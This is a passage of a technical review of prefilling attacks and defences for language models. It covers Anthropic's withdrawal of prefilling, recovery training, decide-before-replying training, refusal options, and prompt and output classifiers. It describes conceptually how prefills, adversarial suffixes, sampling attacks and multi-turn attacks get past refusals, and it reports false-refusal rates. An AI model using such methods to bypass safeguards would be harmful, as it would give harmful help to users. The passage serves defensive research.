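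The problem may not depend on the apology itself. Kim and Kim also substituted other openings and observed that a formulaic one can make a model more sensitive to surface wording even if it contains no refusal. This suggests that repeating the same opening is part of the problem. Repetition also concentrates refusal in a few opening tokens, which is the weakness that prefills exploit.

The experiment used small models and far less safety data than a company would use, so it doesn't show how much false refusal in commercial models comes from templates. But a language model judged the replies, so the scores don't depend on stock phrases.

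### The withdrawal of prefilling and forced tool use

Some developers used prefills to get past false refusals, but they can no longer do this on new Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic already allowed prefilling only when the extended reasoning mode was off. It then ended prefilling, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Structured outputs, the main replacement, had left their test phase only a week earlier.

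Forced tool use ended with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Opus 5.5 doesn't support it either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that both restrictions still apply to the newest models. Some other current models, such as Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, still accept forced tool calls.

Anthropic says it ended prefilling because models have become more capable and better at following instructions, so most tasks that used prefilling no longer need it. This explains why developers can manage without prefills, but not why the service should reject them. The guidance doesn't mention safety.

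According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, forced tool use is restricted because a forced call would skip the model's reasoning, which is always on. The model would then reason inside the tool's arguments, which makes them worse. This resembles the format tax, where models also did worse when they had to reason and format their answer in the same output. Anthropic's page on Opus 5.5 announces the same restriction without giving a reason.

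Forcing a tool call is a kind of prefilling because, as Anthropic's *Define tools* explains, the service writes the start of the reply so that a tool call has to follow. Opus 5 rejects a developer's prefill but accepts a forced tool call, so Anthropic's service can still prefill a model's reply when its customers can't. On the same page, Anthropic writes that its testing found prefilling the reply this way should not reduce performance. That fits poorly with the explanation for Fable 5.1, although the effect may differ between models. Neither statement comes with figures.

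### What replaced them, and what developers lost

Anthropic recommends a different replacement for each former use.

| Former use | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing JSON or a label | An instruction first, then structured outputs or a tool whose schema lists the labels |
| Skipping the introduction | An instruction to answer directly, with code to remove any introduction that remains |
| Getting past a false refusal | A clearly worded request |
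| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to continue |
| Repeating context in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages, or context supplied through tools |
| Forcing a tool call | An instruction that names the tool, with a strict schema for its arguments |

Most of these replacements are instructions, which can't guarantee the first words of a reply the way a prefill did. The advice on false refusals relies on Anthropic's statement that Claude now refuses much more appropriately, but the guidance gives no refusal rates to support that claim.

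The replacement for forced tool calls has a similar gap, because it doesn't guarantee that the model will make the call. In Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, an example program has to record a summary through a tool. The old version forces the call, while the new one asks for it in the user's message and sets a strict schema. The schema guarantees only that the arguments are valid if the model makes the call. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 follows such instructions reliably. The change also means that the model can decline in prose instead of making the call, though Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason for the change.

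Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs on Fable 5.1 or 5.2, so they have to ask for the format and check the result in their own code.

The cheap one-token classifier has no exact successor on the newest models, because their reasoning also counts towards the token limit.

Adding a reasoning field to a tool's schema can also make a harmless request fail. Anthropic warns that if a field asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning, the service may refuse the request as an attempt to extract that reasoning. It suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

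The changes also broke existing programs. The developer ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic had given no transition period, although older models continued to accept prefills. ProAndMax's software turns each prefill into an instruction to begin with the same words, which keeps the code running but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the instruction.

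Some affected developers had used prefills unintentionally. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), from Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, describes failures in conversations that happened to end with an assistant message, which the service treats as a prefill. Agno now adds a user message in these cases. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to models from many companies, warns that a request requiring a tool call works on Fable 5, but the same request fails on Fable 5.1.

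### Prefilling as an auditing tool

When prefilling was removed, outside researchers lost a way to find out what a model knows but won't say. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. For example, one model gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tested which methods helped another language model, acting as an auditor, guess the secret. Prefills were among the most effective. Each one started a sentence that the model would naturally complete with the hidden fact.

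This method uses the same weakness that makes prefills dangerous, except that the prefill gets past a denial instead of a refusal. The results need checking because a model will complete the sentence whether or not it has a secret. Cywiński and colleagues knew the right answer because they had trained the models themselves. An auditor who doesn't know it would have to test whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly, and whether a model without the secret gives it too.

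Researchers can still use prefills on open-weight models and older Claude models, but Anthropic is retiring those Claude models. It retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August. Researchers can apply for continued access to retired models through its External Researcher Access Program. On the newest Claude models, outside auditors have to rely mainly on questions and instructions, which a model that has learned to hide something can answer with a denial.

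## How can refusal be kept working under a fixed opening or format?

Anthropic's newest models no longer accept prefills, which closes one way around refusal. Developers still use format instructions, schemas and forced choices with those models, and anyone can prefill an open-weight model. Other remedies aim to keep refusal working under these constraints. Some change the model's training, some build an option to refuse into the task, and others check the prompt or the reply separately without changing the model.

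### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues took the most direct approach, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that begin harmfully and then refuse. Each example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The software cuts h after k tokens and trains the model to continue with r. Training minimises

α × E[−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where E is the average over the training examples. Half of the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The first term scores only the tokens of the refusal, so the model learns to leave a harmful answer without learning to write one.

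The second term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before the extra training, so the loss rises if the model drifts from its old answers. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used only 256 harmful requests.

The training cut harmful output after a prefill to below 5%, and it also helped against two attacks that use no prefill. One adds a string of characters to the request, found by searching for one that makes a compliant opening more likely. The other repeats the request under many sampling settings.

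| Attack and test set | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Added string, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Added string, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Both attacks work by getting the model past its first few tokens, so these gains fit the diagnosis of shallow alignment. The prefill test was fairly easy, though, because its prefills had at most 40 tokens, well within the 100 used in training. A prefill of several hundred tokens would be harder to recover from.

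Usefulness seems to fall only slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval has about 800 questions, so a drop of that size could be chance. Most of the questions are ordinary instructions, so the test would probably miss new refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### When robustness costs performance

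*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported a clearer drawback. It showed that eight models from 2023 and 2024 gave harmful help when an attacker prefilled the reply or altered the chat template. It then compared defences on Vicuna-7B, the most vulnerable of the open models.

One defence was a system prompt that reminded the model to be responsible. Another, SafeDecoding, adjusts token probabilities to favour safe replies. The third was adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks. The researchers trained on 60% of their examples and tested on the rest. The table gives the attack success rate for two forms of prefill, one with the same words for every request and one tailored to each. MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of 10.

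| Defence | Same prefill | Tailored prefill | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 88.5% | 6.28 |
| Reminder | 63.3% | 86.2% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 90.0% | 83.7% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 23.1% | 30.8% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 1.9% | 6.4% | 6.02 |

More training increased protection but lowered the MT-Bench score. Jiang and colleagues call the loss significant. By their comparison, Vicuna fell from about the level of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to below the 7-billion-parameter one.

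A drop of 0.26 points may be partly noise. *ShallowDefend* gives a margin of error of 0.41 for a similar model's MT-Bench score, although comparing two versions on the same questions is more precise than that margin suggests. Either way, the reminder and SafeDecoding are worse options, because they lowered the score by similar amounts and left most prefills working.

Qi and colleagues' training seemed to have smaller drawbacks, possibly because its second term rewards the model for keeping its old answers. The two studies used different models and tests, so comparing them can't confirm this.

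### Deciding before replying

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, uses shallow alignment instead of trying to remove it. If the first tokens largely settle the rest of a reply, the model can use them to decide explicitly whether to help. Before each reply, it writes one line on what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then writes "comply" or "refuse" on a second line.

The researchers trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning and a very simple reward:

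R = 1 if the decision is correct and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise.

The training conversations used requests already known to be harmful or harmless, so a program could check the decision without a judge model. Without the condition about empty replies, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. In a second version, a judge model scored the reply itself, and the model being trained could also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

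The main tests spread a harmful request over several messages in a conversation. The table gives each model's average share of safe replies on five such tests, and the share of harmless but alarming prompts it refused on two other tests, XSTest and XSB.

| Model | Safe replies | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
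| Llama-3.1-8B, rule as reward | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge as reward | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 6.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, rule as reward | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 7.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, judge as reward | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% | 6.96 |

False refusals are a serious drawback of the defence, although the paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest. With the rule as reward, Qwen3-8B refused more than half of the harmless XSB prompts, up from less than a sixth. Scores on six tests of general ability barely moved, but the researchers ran those tests without the chat template, so the model never wrote its assessment, and the scores don't measure how much the defence worsens answers in a conversation.

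Asking for the two lines in the system prompt, without any training, raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe replies from 46.1% to 71.8% and Llama's from 59.9% to 66.3%. The decision line matters more than the assessment. When the researchers trained Llama without the decision line, safety fell on every test, and on attacks written by people it fell below the original model's level.

### What happens if someone else writes the decision?

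The researchers also replaced the assessment and decision with their own text, which amounts to a prefill. They used 104 harmful requests that the models had not seen in training. Even the untrained models gave only safe replies when the prefilled decision was "refuse". When it was "comply", the untrained models mostly gave harmful help, but the trained ones stayed much safer, and Llama trained with the rule was about as safe as when it made its own decision. So training had changed how the model replies, as well as which decision it writes.

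The researchers tested prefills made of the word "refuse" followed by the first tokens of a real harmful answer. The trained Llama resisted short prefills but became less safe as they grew longer. With long prefills, the trained Qwen3-8B did little better than the untrained version. The defence assumes that an attacker controls only the user's messages, so it offers limited protection where anyone can write freely into the reply.

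The trained models almost never switched to "comply" across 1,248 samples per model with varied sampling settings. When the untrained Llama switched, about two thirds of its replies were harmful.

The output format must also allow the two lines. A schema that allows only a date and a name would block them, just as it would block a refusal in prose. A service can avoid this by having the model decide in its reasoning stage and applying the schema only to the final answer.

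### Training the reasoning stage

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models to assess the request in that stage. GPT-4o graded each attempt on four points:

- whether the reasoning identifies the risk
- whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content
- whether the reasoning and answer agree
- whether the answer offers useful, safe help

The second point addresses a common failure of the R1 models, which often wrote harmful text in their reasoning and then refused in the answer.

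In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of safe replies to disguised harmful requests rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. On another test, the share of replies whose reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 24.6% to 77.9%. The full 671-billion-parameter R1 improved from 38.0% to 73.0% on that measure. Its answers were already safe 94.6% of the time, so testing only the answers would have shown little room for improvement.

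False refusals depended heavily on whether the training included harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. STAR-1 is an earlier method that trains models on examples of safe reasoning.

| Training | False refusals | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| *SAVeR²*, no harmless look-alikes | 47.7% | 99.0% |
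| *SAVeR²*, with harmless look-alikes | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Adding the look-alikes halved the false refusals but lowered the safety score by about three points, to 95.6%. The headline figure of 98.4% matches the version without them, which refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

Sun and colleagues also tried to stop safety training from damaging other skills. Each training step has a direction that improves safety, g_s, and one that improves general reasoning, g_r. If they conflict, meaning that g_s · g_r is negative, the method replaces g_s with

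g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

This removes the part of the safety step that would undo the reasoning step. With g_s = (1, −1) and g_r = (0, 1), the result is (1, 0), which no longer opposes g_r. The guarantee is only approximate and holds only for small steps.

The researchers say the method effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over five tests supports this, falling only from 65.5% to 64.8%. But its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, or from 66 to 56 of the 166 problems. The 14-billion-parameter model showed no such drop, so this may be chance.

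It is less clear how well the method works against a prefill. The training changed the model's predictions throughout its replies to harmful requests, as measured by KL divergence, so its effect is not shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. But a defence that works through reasoning may fail if someone skips the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B resisted most prefills when it reasoned first, but complied with every request at least once when it didn't. Any model trained this way therefore needs to be tested with the reasoning stage left empty.

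### Scoring the whole reply

OpenAI took another approach with "safe completions", which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training taught models to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse, whereas the newer training scores the model's output. A reply that breaks the safety policy loses reward, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and a safe reply earns more the more it helps. If a user asks how a type of lock can fail, a model might explain the general principle but leave out instructions for opening one.

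Safe partial answers could help with required formats, because they fit into a JSON text field, while an apology before the opening brace breaks the format. They also give the model less reason to begin every cautious reply with the same phrase, which Kim and Kim linked to false refusals.

Scoring whole replies doesn't by itself train a model to recover from a prefill, because a model that rarely begins a harmful answer has few chances to abandon one during training. Developers would also have to start some of the training replies with harmful text.

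### Offering a way to refuse

An application developer usually can't retrain the model, but can change the task. Chen and colleagues added refusal as a fifth option to their harmful multiple-choice questions. The prompt still asked the model to choose and explain. The table shows attack success rates on the English questions.

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
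| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

No software enforced the format, so all these models could already have refused in prose. The new option let them refuse while still following the instruction. The large drops in Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore support the idea that following the instruction had previously conflicted with refusing.

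The refusal option hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B, which chose it on only 2.0% of the questions and refused in its own words on another 33.3%. A developer therefore has to test the option on the model they use.

A safety preamble, a system prompt that stresses safety, worked equally well for GPT-4o, cutting the rate from 34.3% to 1.3% without any change to the question. The similar reminder in *ChatBug* left most prefills working. The models differ greatly, which may explain some of the contrast. Another plausible reason is that a preamble can influence how a reply begins, but not when a prefill has already fixed the opening.

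These tests used only harmful questions, so they don't show how often a model would choose the refusal option on a harmless one. Chen and colleagues did check this in a fine-tuning pilot that cut harmful help on 60 new questions from 65.0% to zero. In a first attempt, they had trained only on harmful questions, and the model began refusing harmless multiple-choice questions too, apparently because it had learned to refuse the format. Adding harmless questions in the same format to the training data solved the problem, and accuracy on 60 new harmless questions rose from 86.7% to 93.3%.

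The zero is encouraging but imprecise, because a model that gave harmful help 5% of the time would still score zero on 60 questions about one time in 20. The test questions also had the same format as the training questions, so the pilot doesn't show whether the model would refuse in another format.

### Checking the prompt separately

A separate classifier doesn't depend on whether the model itself refuses. If it reads only the prompt, a prefill can't change its score, because the prefill comes after the text it reads. Kwon's harm probe was protected in the same way. Kwon points out that this protection comes from the probe's position in the text, and that ordinary prompt classifiers such as Llama Guard already have it.

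A classifier that is protected from prefills can still misjudge requests. Kwon's probe flagged 100% of the harmful AdvBench requests and none of the ordinary instructions, but it had been trained on the same kinds of requests. On XSTest, it flagged 12% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The unsafe XSTest prompts scored just below the threshold of 0.5 on average, so the probe presumably missed many of them. When Kwon trained it on harmful requests from several sources, it caught more harmful requests but flagged 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

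Flagging even 12% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous can produce too many false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and about 5,000 are harmless but sound dangerous. A classifier that catches every harmful request and wrongly flags 12% of those 5,000 will flag about 700 requests, about 600 of them harmless. The service would do better to send the flagged requests to a slower, more careful check than to block them all.

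The same signal was less useful for controlling the model. When Kwon added the harm direction throughout the prompt and the reply, the best setting restored refusal on 83% of harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones.

A prompt classifier is immune only to changes in the reply. Rewording the prompt can change its score, and so can format instructions and forced choices, because they are part of the prompt. A classifier that reads only the latest message can also miss a harmful request spread over a conversation.

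### Checking the output

An output classifier reads what the model has written, so it can catch harmful text whatever led the model to produce it. When the format allows only a short answer, such as the letter "B" or the number 40, the classifier also has to read the question, because the answer means nothing without it. If the service shows the reply as the model writes it, the classifier has to act before the harmful part reaches the user.

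In 2025, Jiang and colleagues thought such detectors could handle prefills effectively, but wrote that services used them less often because of delays and false alarms. Anthropic and Google now run classifiers or filters that can override a schema.

### Why open-weight models can't rely on outside checks

Whoever runs an open-weight model also runs the software around it, and can leave out the classifier, the safety preamble, the refusal option or any method that corrects the model's activations while it writes. Only changes to the weights stay with the model when someone downloads it.

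Further training can weaken those changes too. When Qi and colleagues trained their recovery-trained model on harmless data, it lost less of its safety than the original model did. Training on harmful examples could still undo its refusals, though often less completely than in the original.

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has more control because it chooses the training objective. It can add Qi and colleagues' penalty on changes to the first five tokens. In two further attacks through fine-tuning, the penalty reduced harmful output from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 79.5% to 8.1% and from 90.9% to 10.9%. On one harmless task, the model solved 37.4% of a set of school mathematics problems when fine-tuned with the penalty, compared with 41.7% without it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train without the penalty.

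### Which remedies have faced attackers who adapt?

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Most of the results above come from fixed attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. *ShallowDefend* replayed scripted conversations, so the attacker's next message never depended on what the model had just written. The paper lists adaptive attackers as an open limitation. Even with these fixed scripts, conversations written by human attackers were the hardest test, and the trained models replied safely to only 59% to 75% of them.

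Chen and colleagues tested single messages, and Jiang and colleagues trained and tested on the same types of attack. Neither study shows what happens once an attacker knows about the defence.

Qi and colleagues came closer to testing an adaptive attack with the added strings, because that attack uses a model's own weights to find a string that works. It still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests after recovery training. But it searches for a string that produces a compliant opening, and the training teaches the model to abandon such openings. An attacker who knew this could aim for a longer stretch of the harmful answer, and Qi and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks may defeat their method.

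Sun and colleagues tested the same string search and two attacks in which a language model keeps revising the request. *SAVeR²* blocked 96% to 98% of these attacks, compared with 84% to 92% for STAR-1. This is an adaptive test only if the attacks were developed against the trained model itself, and the published table doesn't show whether they were. All three attacks change the prompt, so the results don't show how the model would handle a prefill.

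Classifiers have had the most demanding tests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) screen both prompts and outputs. Anthropic tested them with thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to break a system and can change tactics as they learn. This defence suits hosted models, because users of open-weight models can remove it.
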